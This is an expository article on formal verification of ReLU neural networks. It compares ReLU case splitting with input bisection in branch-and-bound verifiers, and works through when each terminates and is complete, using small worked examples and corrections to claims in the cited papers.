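# Termination and completeness in neural network verification: input bisection versus ReLU case splitting

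## Neural network queries, bounds and the two ways to split

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that proves how a trained network behaves across a whole region of inputs. Testing usually can't do this, because it tries inputs one at a time and most regions contain infinitely many. A verifier either proves that the network satisfies a stated property everywhere in the region or produces an input that violates it. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes robustness as the most studied property, meaning, for example, that small changes to an image should not change its label. He also gives the example of a collision-avoidance network, which should turn an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, trace the first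 method to a 2001 paper by Zakrzewski on networks with one hidden layer. Verifying non-trivial networks became feasible only around 2017.

A verifier can sometimes answer a query with a single quick calculation. Otherwise, it splits the problem and tries again on each piece. It can divide the input region into smaller regions or divide the problem into cases based on the network's internal state. The type of split and the calculation used on each piece determine whether the process terminates and what answer it gives.

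### The network and the query

The networks considered here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which takes a number z (its pre-activation) and outputs max(z, 0). A unit has two phases, active when it outputs z unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. Between layers of ReLUs, the network only multiplies by weights and adds constants, so fixing the phase of every unit makes the output an affine function of the input. The inputs that share one pattern of phases form a polyhedron. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that finitely many polyhedra cover the input region and the network is affine on each. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, many of which don't occur for any input.

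A query consists of a network, an input region and a property. The region here is a box, with one interval for each input coordinate. Bunel and colleagues reduce the property to the sign of a single number. If the property is c·y > b for an output vector y, they append a final layer that computes f = c·y − b. They express an "and" of several inequalities as a minimum and an "or" as a maximum. The result is still a ReLU network, since max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2020) uses this identity for the same purpose. For robustness, f is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label.

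The query is then whether f(x) ≥ 0, or f(x) > 0, for every x in the box. The margin is the smallest value of f on the box. The property holds if the margin is positive and fails for some input if it is negative. The choice between ≥ and > matters only when the margin is exactly zero, a case that causes problems later.

Sign conventions differ between papers. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) count positive outputs as unsafe and pose the query as a search for an unsafe input, so "SAT" means the property fails and "UNSAT" means it holds.

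### Why one pass gives a loose bound

Finding the margin exactly takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz note that deciding queries of the form f(x) ≥ 0 is NP-complete for piecewise linear networks. Verifiers therefore start with a bounding method, a fast calculation that returns a guaranteed lower bound for f. If the bound is at least zero, the property holds. If it is negative, the property may still hold, because the bound may be well below the true minimum.

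Bunel and colleagues use a network small enough to check by hand. With two inputs, each in [−2, 2], and the property y > −5, it reduces to

f(x₁, x₂) = 5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

This is 5 − |x₁ + x₂|, so the margin is 1, reached at the corner (2, 2). The simplest bounding method is interval arithmetic, which computes an interval for each quantity, layer by layer. Both pre-activations lie in [−4, 4], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 4], and f ≥ 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. Because this bound is negative, it does not prove the property. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although one outputs zero whenever the other is positive.

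A tighter method keeps track of how each output depends on its pre-activation. Take one ReLU with pre-activation z in [l, u], where l < 0 < u. The computed bounds allow both phases, so the unit is unstable. Its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The triangle with those three corners is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, and three linear inequalities describe it, where a is the output of the unit:

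- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The triangle relaxation replaces the ReLU with this triangle. At z = 0 the true output is zero, but the upper line is at −ul/(u − l), which is 2 for the interval [−4, 4]. The bounding method has to allow for this slack between the graph and the upper line. Once the phase is known, there is no slack, because the output is exactly 0 if u ≤ 0 and exactly z if l ≥ 0. If [l, u] shrinks while l < 0 < u, the slack shrinks too, since it is at most a quarter of the interval's width, but it never reaches zero.

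A linear program can minimise f subject to the triangles of all the units at once. That is accurate but slow. Linear bound propagation, the family that includes CROWN and that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, group under the name LiRPA, gets a similar result with operations that suit a graphics processor. It works backwards from the output:

1. Write f as a linear function of the last layer of ReLU outputs.
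2. Replace each ReLU output by a line in its pre-activation. Inactive units become 0 and active units become z. An unstable unit with a negative weight gets the upper line of the triangle. With a positive weight it gets a lower line αz, for any α between 0 and 1.
3. Repeat through the earlier layers until only the inputs remain.
4. Minimise the resulting linear function over the box by taking the worse end of each coordinate's interval.

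The same procedure gives l and u for each hidden unit, with that unit treated as the output. On the toy network, both units enter f with weight −1, so both get upper lines, (z + 4)/2 and (4 − z)/2, where z = x₁ + x₂. These sum to 4 for every z, so the lower bound on f is 5 − 4 = 1, the exact margin. Bunel and colleagues print −3 and 5 as the refined bounds on y at this point, but these are the interval bounds on y + 5. They can't be bounds on y, which falls to −4 at (2, 2).

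Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the free slope α. In *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network equivalent to f = ReLU(ReLU(3x − 2y) + 1), with x and y in [0, 1]. They use slope 1 for the inner unit, get a lower limit of −1, and have to split. Slope 0 would have given a lower limit of 1 and finished the proof. Xu and colleagues choose the slopes by gradient ascent. Since the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later ones, the resulting bound can be tighter than one from a linear program with fixed l and u.

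Splitting is still necessary even with better slopes. Shmuel and Katz point out that relaxing each neuron separately inherently limits precision, and that bounds that tie several neurons together are tighter but take more computation.

### The branch-and-bound loop

Verifiers of this kind share one outer procedure, branch and bound. For the query f(x) ≥ 0 it runs as follows:

1. Put the whole problem on a list of open pieces.
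2. Take a piece off the list and run the bounding method on it. If the lower limit is at least zero, discard the piece, since no violation can be in it.
3. Otherwise look for a counterexample by running the real network on one or more inputs from the piece. If f is negative at any of them, stop and report the violation.
4. If none turns up, split the piece, put the parts on the list, and return to step 2.
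5. When the list is empty, report that the property holds.

Step 3 varies a good deal. A linear program returns the point at which its relaxed version of f is smallest. That point is a natural candidate, but it may be spurious, meaning that it violates the relaxed problem but not the real one. Yin and colleagues run the network on a point found by a constraint solver and, each time they tighten the input box, also try points on its boundary and in its middle. The version in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) reports a violation only when an upper bound on f over an entire piece is negative. It never evaluates single inputs, so it has to isolate a piece made up entirely of counterexamples.

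*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) traces a full run on a network with two inputs, four ReLUs and a property of the form o + 14 ≥ 0. The first pass gives a lower bound of −7 and a spurious counterexample. The verifier splits on one ReLU, then on others where the bound is still negative, and finishes after four splits and nine calls to the bounding method. The run forms a binary tree whose five leaves are the subproblems that needed no further splitting. Checking every combination of states for the four ReLUs would have taken 16 calls.

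### Two splits on one network

The toy network shows how the two cuts differ. Suppose that the bounding method is interval arithmetic, which gave −3 on the full box.

Input bisection halves the box along one coordinate. Cutting at x₁ = 0 leaves x₁ + x₂ between −2 and 4 in one half and between −4 and 2 in the other, which raises the lower bound on f to 5 − 4 − 2 = −1 in both. Cutting each half at x₂ = 0 gives four squares, each with a lower bound of 1, which completes the proof. Both units are still unstable in two of those squares, where x₁ + x₂ ranges from −2 to 2 and the kink, the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 on which the units change phase, passes through the square. The proof succeeds because the bounds are tighter on smaller squares, and their error is now less than the margin by which f satisfies the property.

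ReLU splitting divides the input region along the kink, x₁ + x₂ = 0. In one case the first unit is active, so x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The second unit's pre-activation is then at most zero, so that unit is inactive and f = 5 − (x₁ + x₂) ≥ 1. The other case is symmetric. Two leaves are therefore enough, and the calculation on each is exact.

The gain depends on whether the bounding method uses the new constraint. Plain interval arithmetic cannot represent a diagonal line. If it bounds the second unit from the original box alone, that unit may still output 4, and the limit in the active case stays at −3. A linear program includes the new constraint with the others. Xu and colleagues prove that linear bound propagation can drop the constraint, so a verifier may fix the phase of every ReLU, including phases that conflict, and still have no answer.

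Bunel and colleagues describe the practical tradeoffs between the two splits. Bisecting an input changes only two numbers in the description of the box, never creates an empty piece, and makes it easy to tighten the intervals in every layer. A ReLU split may create an empty piece and may do little to tighten the intervals in layers before the chosen unit, but it removes that unit's relaxation error. A large network also has far more units to split than inputs. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, a standard benchmark, have 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs; one of the digit classifiers that Yin and colleagues list has 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden units. Ugare and colleagues accordingly bisect inputs on ACAS Xu and split ReLUs on image classifiers.

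ReLU case splitting terminates because a network has finitely many ReLU units. After n splits on a path, each on a different unit, every phase is fixed, whereas input bisection can keep halving a box forever. This advantage is limited to piecewise linear units. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes a verifier that splits pre-activation ranges at zero for several kinds of unit. Each half becomes exact for ReLU, but for the smooth tanh function each half only gets a tighter envelope.

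### Sound, terminating, complete

A verifier is *sound* if every "property holds" answer it gives is true. Xu and colleagues observe that branch and bound is sound if its bounding method is, because the pieces cover the region and valid lower limits on all of them together give a valid proof for the whole region. A bad choice of split wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. An implementation of a sound method can still have bugs that make it unsound, and *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides tests meant to expose them.

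A verifier *terminates* if it stops after finitely many steps on every query, whatever it reports. This is easy to achieve, since a single pass of interval arithmetic terminates, and so does a loop with a budget. For example, the recurrent-network verifier just mentioned returns "Unknown" when its depth budget runs out.

From here on, we call a verifier *complete* if it correctly answers yes or no to every query in finite time. This guarantee is demanding, and papers define it in several conflicting ways.

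Liu and colleagues define completeness, soundness and termination separately. They call a solver complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real, but it must also be sound and terminate to always give the right answer. Yin and colleagues use the same two completeness conditions to describe their own verifier, LayerSAR, and leave termination out of the definition. Read literally, this definition counts a program that computes forever as complete, since it never returns "unknown" and never reports a false violation. Their completeness theorem does establish termination when the property holds, at a splitting depth no greater than the number of units still unstable after the first pass.

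Xu and colleagues' definition of completeness requires a definite "yes/no" answer "given sufficient time". It doesn't specify how much time is sufficient or how a user could know beforehand, so a user whose search has run for a week cannot tell from the definition whether to keep waiting. It also leaves the truth of the "yes" to a separate definition of soundness.

Other definitions of completeness cover only true properties. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a complete algorithm as one that predicts every true property to be true. By that standard, a verifier that proves every true property and runs forever on every false one would be both sound and complete.

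Boetius and colleagues define completeness most strictly, requiring a counterexample or a proof for any network "in a finite amount of time". They give bisection with interval arithmetic, taking pieces in first-in, first-out order, as an example that meets this requirement. They set no condition on the margin, but the claim fails for some queries whose margin is zero. Two tools advertised as complete may therefore offer different guarantees, and a buyer cannot tell from the word alone what happens on a false property or a boundary case.

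In practice, a time limit usually ends the search. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every instance in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition had one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. "Unknown" and a timeout both scored zero, so a search that needed one more minute scored the same as one that would never have ended.

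## Making ReLU case splitting end with an answer

### A finite tree

Suppose the first bounding pass leaves N units unstable. Each ReLU split fixes the phase of one of them, so no path down the search tree contains more than N splits. The tree therefore has at most 2ᴺ leaves, and a verifier that builds all of them makes 2ᴺ − 1 splits. On a leaf at depth N, every phase is fixed, so the network is affine there.

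For this argument to hold, the verifier must never split the same unit twice on one path, and it should keep the tightest interval it has found for each unit. Bounds recomputed on a smaller piece can be looser than the parent's, for instance when gradient ascent stops at a worse slope, and a stable unit can then look unstable again. Intersecting the new interval with the parent's prevents this.

The limit of 2ᴺ holds for any order of splits, but the order affects how much of the tree the verifier visits. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) ask whether the network f = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1], can fall to −0.5. If the verifier splits first on the unit that reads 2x₁, the inactive case closes at once, because x₁ ≤ 0 makes the other unit inactive too and f is 0. Swisa and Katz write that splitting first on the other unit doesn't settle the phase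 of the 2x₁ unit in either case. That is true only when the other unit is inactive, because when it is active, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0 and the 2x₁ unit is active too.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can choose the splits, and the search will end even if the policy is bad. The penalty for a split is the number of splits the verifier later makes in that subtree, divided by the worst case of 2ᵏ − 1 for k undecided units. On the ACAS Xu networks, the policy cut average solving time by 5.88% to 56.20%.

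### How many phase patterns occur

Geometry limits how many of the 2ᴺ phase patterns can occur. In a single hidden layer with d inputs, each unit's kink is a hyperplane (a line when d = 2). The N hyperplanes cut the input space into regions, and each phase pattern that occurs corresponds to one region. Let R(N, d) be the largest possible number of regions.

Now add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last one cuts in two every region that it crosses and leaves the others alone. The earlier N − 1 hyperplanes divide it into sections, one for each region it crosses. It has dimension d − 1, so there are at most R(N − 1, d − 1) sections. Hence

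R(N, d) ≤ R(N − 1, d) + R(N − 1, d − 1).

Since R(0, d) = R(N, 0) = 1, Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients gives, by induction,

R(N, d) ≤ C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d).

If a ReLU counts as active when its input is exactly at the kink, a few extra activation patterns may occur only at kinks. Shifting each kink slightly turns these patterns into ordinary regions, so the limit covers them too.

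For 20 units and two inputs, the sum is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, compared with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A second layer can cut each region again, so the limits multiply. Two layers of ten units on two inputs have at most 56 × 56 = 3,136 patterns. The saving disappears when there are at least as many inputs as units (d ≥ N), because the sum then equals 2ᴺ. A layer in which each unit depends only on its own input has all 2ᴺ patterns. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so it can benefit far more than an image classifier.

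To benefit, a verifier must detect empty pieces. Suppose it splits the 20 units in a fixed order and uses an exact test to check whether each piece is empty. At depth k it finds at most R(k, 2) non-empty pieces, and summing over k from 0 to 19 gives at most 1,350 splits. Without these tests, it may make 1,048,575 splits.

### Every phase fixed and still no answer

Wasted time is the milder consequence of missing an empty piece. The worse one is ending without an answer, and Xu and colleagues demonstrate it with the function f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] and the property f ≥ 0. Two separate units compute the same quantity, so f is zero everywhere and the property holds. With the best slope, linear bound propagation gives −0.5 on the whole interval, so the verifier has to split. Fixing both phases produces four leaves:

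| Added unit | Subtracted unit | f on the leaf | Bound from plain propagation | Inputs in the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x − x | 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 | −1 ≤ x < 0 |
| inactive | active | −x | −1 | none |
| active | inactive | x | −1 | none |

Plain propagation replaces each fixed unit with 0 or x, then minimises the result over all of [−1, 1]. It ignores the inequalities that define the leaf, so its bound is −1 on two leaves that contain no input. (A remark in the paper's appendix wrongly says that the matching phases are the impossible ones.) The overall bound is now −1, worse than before the splits, and no ReLU is left to split. This proves the paper's Theorem 3.1, which states that branch and bound is incomplete when it relies on linear bound propagation alone.

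The failure depends on the order of splits. One split is enough if the verifier splits the subtracted unit first and optimises the slope α of the other. If the subtracted unit is active, f ≥ αx − x, which is 0 for α = 1. If it is inactive, f ≥ αx, which is 0 for α = 0. A single bisection of the input at x = 0 would also finish the proof. A verifier that splits the added unit first gets a lower bound of −1 in both halves and ends with the four leaves in the table. The theorem still holds, because a complete verifier can't rely on splitting the right unit first.

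### Linear programming at the leaves

Xu and colleagues repair the method with a linear program. Once every phase is fixed, each pre-activation is an affine function of x, so each phase becomes a linear inequality on the input. A solver can then check whether any input in the box satisfies all these inequalities. Theorem 3.2 states that the search is complete if linear programming detects every infeasible leaf, meaning every empty piece that the verifier can't split further.

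Read literally, that condition is too weak. Consider f = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1 on [−1, 1], again with two separate units. This equals ReLU(x) + 0.1, so its margin is 0.1. The bound on the whole interval is −0.4. Suppose the verifier splits the unit with weight 2 and then the other. On the leaf where both are active, the network computes x + 0.1, but plain propagation minimises this over the whole interval and gets −0.9. The leaf contains every x from 0 to 1, so an emptiness test won't remove it. The proof of Theorem 3.2 assumes that propagation finds the exact minimum on each non-empty leaf, which is false here.

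The solver therefore has to minimise f on the leaf as well as check whether the leaf is empty. Minimising x + 0.1 subject to x ≥ 0 gives 0.1, which closes the leaf. Xu and colleagues' algorithm does this because it uses the linear program to compute a bound. An implementer working only from the theorem might omit the minimisation.

Minimising f also handles strict inequalities. A linear program can't express x < 0, so it uses x ≤ 0. In the table's third leaf, only x = 0 satisfies the relaxed constraints, and the solver reports that the leaf is not empty. The minimum of −x there is 0, which still proves f ≥ 0. The relaxed inequality is harmless in general because a unit whose pre-activation is zero outputs zero in either phase, so every point the program allows is a real input with the correct value of f.

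With this repair, ReLU splitting is complete in the strict sense. At each fully split leaf, an exact solver finds that the leaf contains no input, that its minimum satisfies the property, or that some input violates it. There are at most 2ᴺ leaves, so the search ends with a correct yes or no on every query, including those whose margin is exactly zero. Real solvers work to a tolerance, which weakens the guarantee.

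### When to call the solver

Linear programs are slow, so Xu and colleagues rarely call the solver. In their full algorithm, they call it when the list of open pieces reaches a threshold η, which they set to 12,000 because GPU memory is limited. They argue that the pieces checked at that point include the worst case, in which the verifier has split every unit.

This is wrong for small trees. With N unstable units, the list can never hold more than 2ᴺ pieces, so with 13 or fewer units it holds at most 8,192 and can't reach 12,000. In the two-ReLU example, the list stops at two pieces, both empty and both with a bound of −1. A program that followed only the threshold rule would have nothing left to split and would never call the solver. Larger networks can get stuck in the same way if most pieces close early and the list stays short.

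An earlier passage of the same paper gives a better rule, which is to use linear programming when further splitting no longer improves the bounds or when the verifier has split all the unstable units. Completeness needs the second condition, and an implementation should apply it to each leaf, however long the list is. The threshold still helps save time. When the solver closes a piece, Xu and colleagues try its parent next, and if the parent closes too, they discard everything below it.

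### Multipliers in place of a solver

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds the split constraints into bound propagation. If a split makes a unit with pre-activation z active, then z ≥ 0 on the piece, so f − βz is no greater than f there for any β ≥ 0. The minimum of f − βz over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound for f on the piece. For an inactive unit, where z ≤ 0, the method adds βz instead. Each β is a Lagrange multiplier, and the code implements it as one extra term when passing the linear function back through a layer.

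Any non-negative multipliers β give a sound bound, and gradient ascent searches for the ones that give the highest bound. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the intervals for hidden units held fixed, the best multipliers and slopes together give exactly the optimal value of the linear program with split constraints.

When the constraints on a leaf contradict each other, its lower bound can be raised without limit. Take f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) and the leaf where the added unit is inactive and the subtracted unit is active. This leaf requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, and its affine function is 0.5 − x. Adding βx and subtracting γ(x − 0.5), with β = 1 + γ, cancels x and leaves 0.5 + 0.5γ, which can be made arbitrarily large by increasing γ. In linear programming terms, the problem is infeasible and its dual is unbounded. The verifier needs no separate test for contradictions, because it already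 discards any piece whose bound is high enough to prove the property.

Theorem 3.3 of the β-CROWN paper states that β-CROWN with ReLU splitting is sound and complete. The completeness proof relies on the bound being concave in the multipliers once every phase is fixed, so that gradient ascent converges to the best value. But convergence guarantees that value only in the limit, and a verifier stops after finitely many steps.

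The third leaf in the table shows the difference. There f = −x, and adding βx for the inactive unit gives (β − 1)x, whose minimum on [−1, 1] is −|β − 1|. The best value is 0, at β = 1. It doesn't grow without limit, because x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 have the point x = 0 in common. In their experiments Wang and colleagues run 20 steps of the optimiser Adam, with a learning rate of 0.05 that shrinks by a factor of 0.98 each time. Start from zero multipliers. The other multiplier stays at zero, and the gradient for β is constant, so each step moves β by the full learning rate:

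β = 0.05 × (1 + 0.98 + … + 0.98¹⁹) ≈ 0.83.

The bound is then about −0.17, so the leaf stays open. After 25 steps the bound is about −0.01, and the next step overshoots. A leaf with the same shape but a minimum of 0.2 would have closed within the 20 steps, with a bound of about 0.03. When the exact minimum is positive, an optimiser that converges proves the property after finitely many steps. When it is zero, the bound is negative for every choice of multipliers except the best one, and an iterative method may keep approaching that choice without ever reaching it.

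Wang and colleagues suggest a line search, which picks the best step length along the gradient direction. On this leaf, an exact line search reaches β = 1. With several multipliers it can get stuck, because the bound is piecewise linear and a supergradient at a point where the pieces meet may point in a direction that lowers the bound. For the function −3|β₁ − 1| − |β₂ − 2| at the point (1, 1), the vector (3, 1) is a valid supergradient, yet every step along it lowers the value. The search would therefore stay at (1, 1) instead of reaching the maximum at (1, 2). Solving an exact linear program at the leaf avoids this problem.

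The β-CROWN loop also stops when the upper and lower bounds on the minimum of f come within a tolerance δ of each other, or when the list of open pieces reaches its maximum length. If either happens while the lower bound is negative and the verifier has found no violation, the result is inconclusive. Wang and colleagues note that most real runs finish or time out before the verifier has split every unstable unit. The gap at the leaves therefore matters mainly for small networks and for anyone relying on the claim that the verifier is complete.

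### Why Reluplex has to split

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the simplex method for linear programs and tries to postpone case splitting for as long as possible. It treats the input z and output a of each ReLU as separate variables that may temporarily violate a = max(z, 0). Simplex steps repair violated linear constraints, and further steps repair violated ReLU constraints. If the current values satisfy all the constraints, they describe a counterexample. If the linear constraints contradict one another, no counterexample exists.

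Repairs can undo each other. For example, we can search for an input in [−4, 4] where f = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 1 is at most 0. No such input exists, because f is never less than 1 on this interval. If z stands for x and a ≥ 0 for the ReLU output, then f = a − z/2 + 1.

1. Start at z = 0, a = 0. The ReLU pair agrees, but f = 1 breaks the constraint f ≤ 0.
2. A simplex step raises z to 2, which brings f down to 0. Now the pair disagrees, since max(2, 0) is not 0.
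3. Setting z back to 0 repairs the pair and returns the search to its starting point.

Choosing other repairs won't produce an answer either. No input has f ≤ 0, so no assignment satisfies every constraint. But the linear constraints alone have solutions, such as z = 2 and a = 0, so simplex never finds a contradiction. Tighter bounds on z and a would settle this small example, but in general tightening bounds leaves some units undecided.

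Splitting the ReLU ends the loop. In the active case, a = z and z ≥ 0, so f = z/2 + 1. In the inactive case, a = 0 and z ≤ 0, so f = 1 − z/2. Both give f ≥ 1, so simplex refutes both cases. Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits a unit once its count passes a limit, so it makes only finitely many repairs between splits. The simplex steps also need a pivoting rule that prevents cycling, such as Bland's rule. Under these conditions, the whole search ends because the tree of splits is finite.

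### The worst case

Every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case. Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violation exists. Given the phase pattern of a violation, a linear program can confirm it quickly.

Finding one is hard because a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied. A clause here is an "or" of three literals, each a different variable or its negation. Give the network one input xᵢ in [0, 1] per variable and add up two kinds of term:

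- For each variable, xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1). This equals the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1.
- For each clause, ReLU(1 − ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ − ℓ₃), where each ℓ is xᵢ, or 1 − xᵢ for a negated variable.

The sum s is 0 at any assignment that satisfies the formula. If no assignment does, s is at least 1 everywhere. In that case, rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 leaves some clause false, so its three literals all round to 0. Their values ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are then the rounding distances, which s already includes, and the clause's own term brings the total to at least 1. The query s − ½ ≥ 0 therefore has a margin of at least ½ if the formula is unsatisfiable and exactly −½ if it is satisfiable, so verification is hard even when the margin is far from zero.

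NP-completeness alone doesn't determine how fast the running time must grow. Researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT on n variables needs time exponential in n. The hypothesis implies that this is true even for formulas with at most a fixed multiple of n clauses. The construction above uses one unstable unit per variable and one per clause, so a complete verifier would need time exponential in the network's number of unstable units in the worst case.

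The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with a proof formalised in the proof checker Lean. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Lower bounds for verification that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported. NP-completeness still holds because it never depended on the hypothesis.

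This doesn't make verifiers faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. Encoding a network's arithmetic as 3-SAT also adds many Boolean variables, so a subexponential algorithm for the formula need not be subexponential in N.

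Good bounds do far more to keep the tree small. On an image classifier with 3,172 ReLUs, Xu and colleagues' verifier used 96,755 branches on average for the hardest group of properties, fewer than the 131,072 leaves of a complete tree on 17 unstable ReLUs. Of the runs in that group, 13% timed out.

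## Proving a property by input bisection: when it ends and how many boxes it takes

Input bisection has no finite list of cases to work through, so the search ends only if the bounds become tight enough to prove the property on every box. The box size needed depends on the margin.

### A positive margin is enough

Let the width w of a box be the length of its longest side. Suppose that on every box in the input region, the lower bound falls short of the true minimum of f by at most Kw, for some fixed constant K. Suppose also that the margin m is positive. On a box of width m/K or less, f is at least m, so the lower bound is at least

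m − K · (m/K) = 0.

The verifier proves f ≥ 0 on that box and discards it. For the strict property f > 0, the width has to be below m/K.

Now let the verifier always bisect the longest side. It never cuts a side that is already m/K or shorter, because it would have discarded the box by then. A side of length D therefore goes through at most log₂(KD/m) halvings, rounded up. If each of the d inputs ranges over an interval of length D, with KD ≥ m, every path down the tree ends and the number of leaves is below

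(2KD/m)ᵈ.

For interval arithmetic, K can be computed from the weights. An affine layer turns input intervals into an output interval whose width is at most the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A ReLU never widens an interval. Applying these bounds layer by layer gives K as the sum, over all paths from an input to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along the path. The true minimum and the lower bound both lie in the final interval, so they differ by at most Kw.

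The network f = 5 − |x₁ + x₂| from the first section has four such paths, each with product 1, so K = 4. Its margin is 1 and each input ranges over an interval of length 4. The theorem guarantees that boxes of width 1/4 are small enough. Covering the input region takes 256 boxes of that width, but four larger boxes were enough in practice.

The estimate is far more pessimistic on real networks. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50, and about 78 billion paths lead to each output. The user also doesn't know m in advance, so although the theorem guarantees that the search ends, it is of little use for predicting when.

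Linear bound propagation also satisfies the condition, because the slack in each relaxed ReLU is at most proportional to the width of its pre-activation interval. Its K is usually much smaller. Since the number of boxes scales with K^d, a modest improvement in the bounds can greatly reduce it.

### ReluVal's convergence proof

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known convergence proof for neural networks and presents the verifier ReluVal. ReluVal bisects inputs and, by default, tests the midpoint of each box for a violation. It uses symbolic intervals, which bound each unit by linear functions of the inputs for as long as possible. This reduced the error of the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain interval arithmetic. If K fell in the same proportion, the worst-case number of boxes for five inputs would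 fall by a factor of about 16,000.

The proof itself is about plain interval arithmetic. Let L be a constant such that the output interval on any box is at most L times as wide as the box. Cut each input's interval into N equal parts, compute an output interval for each small box, and take the union. Wang and colleagues cite a textbook theorem to conclude that the union is wider than the true output range by at most

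2L · w/N,

where w is the width of the original box. The factor 2 covers an error of at most Lw/N at each end of the range. A verifier of f ≥ 0 only uses the lower end. Brucker and Stell, in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, have since formalised convergence under splitting in the proof assistant Isabelle.

The formula printed for the union is wrong because it combines the first part of every input's interval, then the second part of every interval, and so on, which gives only N boxes along the diagonal. Covering a d-dimensional box takes all Nᵈ combinations. The mistake matters even for an affine function such as f = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 on [0, 1]² with N = 2. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0 on each of the two diagonal squares, so the formula would imply f ≥ 0 on the whole domain. But f = −0.5 at (0, 1), which lies in neither square. ReluVal's algorithm is not affected, because bisection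 keeps both halves of every box and so covers the whole region.

The mistake also makes convergence look faster than it is. According to the text, using N pieces makes the error N times smaller. With the correct union, the error bound is proportional to the number of boxes raised to the power −1/d, where d is the number of inputs. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, a bound ten times tighter requires 100,000 times as many boxes.

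A more basic limit is that the theorem guarantees an accurate output range but not a verdict. For any tolerance above zero, some finite N brings the error below it. Proving f ≥ 0 requires an error below the margin m, and when m = 0 the theorem gives no such N. The paper's introduction says that refinement "always converges in finite steps", which is true for any fixed accuracy, but refinement may never settle whether the property holds. In practice, ReluVal stops after a preset number of iterations and reports a timeout. Liu and colleagues call every method in their survey terminating, which is true of ReluVal because of this cap.

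Wang and colleagues also expect faster convergence on stable networks, because these have low Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast their outputs can change as the inputs change. But the L in the proof is the constant for the interval calculation, which can be large even when the network's own constant is small. For example, the two-unit function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) from the previous section has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but for positive x interval arithmetic returns an interval twice as wide as the box, so L = 2.

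### Two ReLUs that share a kink

The same pair of units shows what bisection does as the margin shrinks. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + m on [−1, 2],

with the property f ≥ 0. The function equals m everywhere, so m is also the margin. Both units change phase at x = 0. Bisection never cuts there, because every cut lies at −1 + 3k/2ⁿ for whole numbers k and n, and this is zero only if 3k = 2ⁿ, which is impossible.

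On a box [l, u] with l < 0 < u, linear bound propagation bounds f from below by a linear function of x, whose minimum lies at an end of the box. If α is the slope chosen for the added unit, this function exceeds m by αl at the left end and by −(1 − α)u at the right end, and both of these are negative or zero. The best α makes them equal, which gives the lower bound

m − u|l|/(u + |l|).

After n halvings, the box that contains 0 has width 3/2ⁿ, and the kink divides it in the ratio 1:2 or 2:1. Either way the bound is

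m − (2/3)/2ⁿ.

On every other box both units are stable and the bound is exactly m. Each time the verifier bisects a box, it immediately proves the property on one half and goes on to bisect the half that contains the kink. For m = 0.01 it needs 7 levels, since (2/3)/64 is above 0.01 and (2/3)/128 is below it. For m = 0.000001 it needs 20. For m = 0 the bound on the box containing the kink is negative at every level, so the search never ends, even though no input violates the property.

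This last outcome depends on the region's endpoints. On [−1, 1], the first cut falls exactly on the kink, so a single bisection proves the property even for m = 0.

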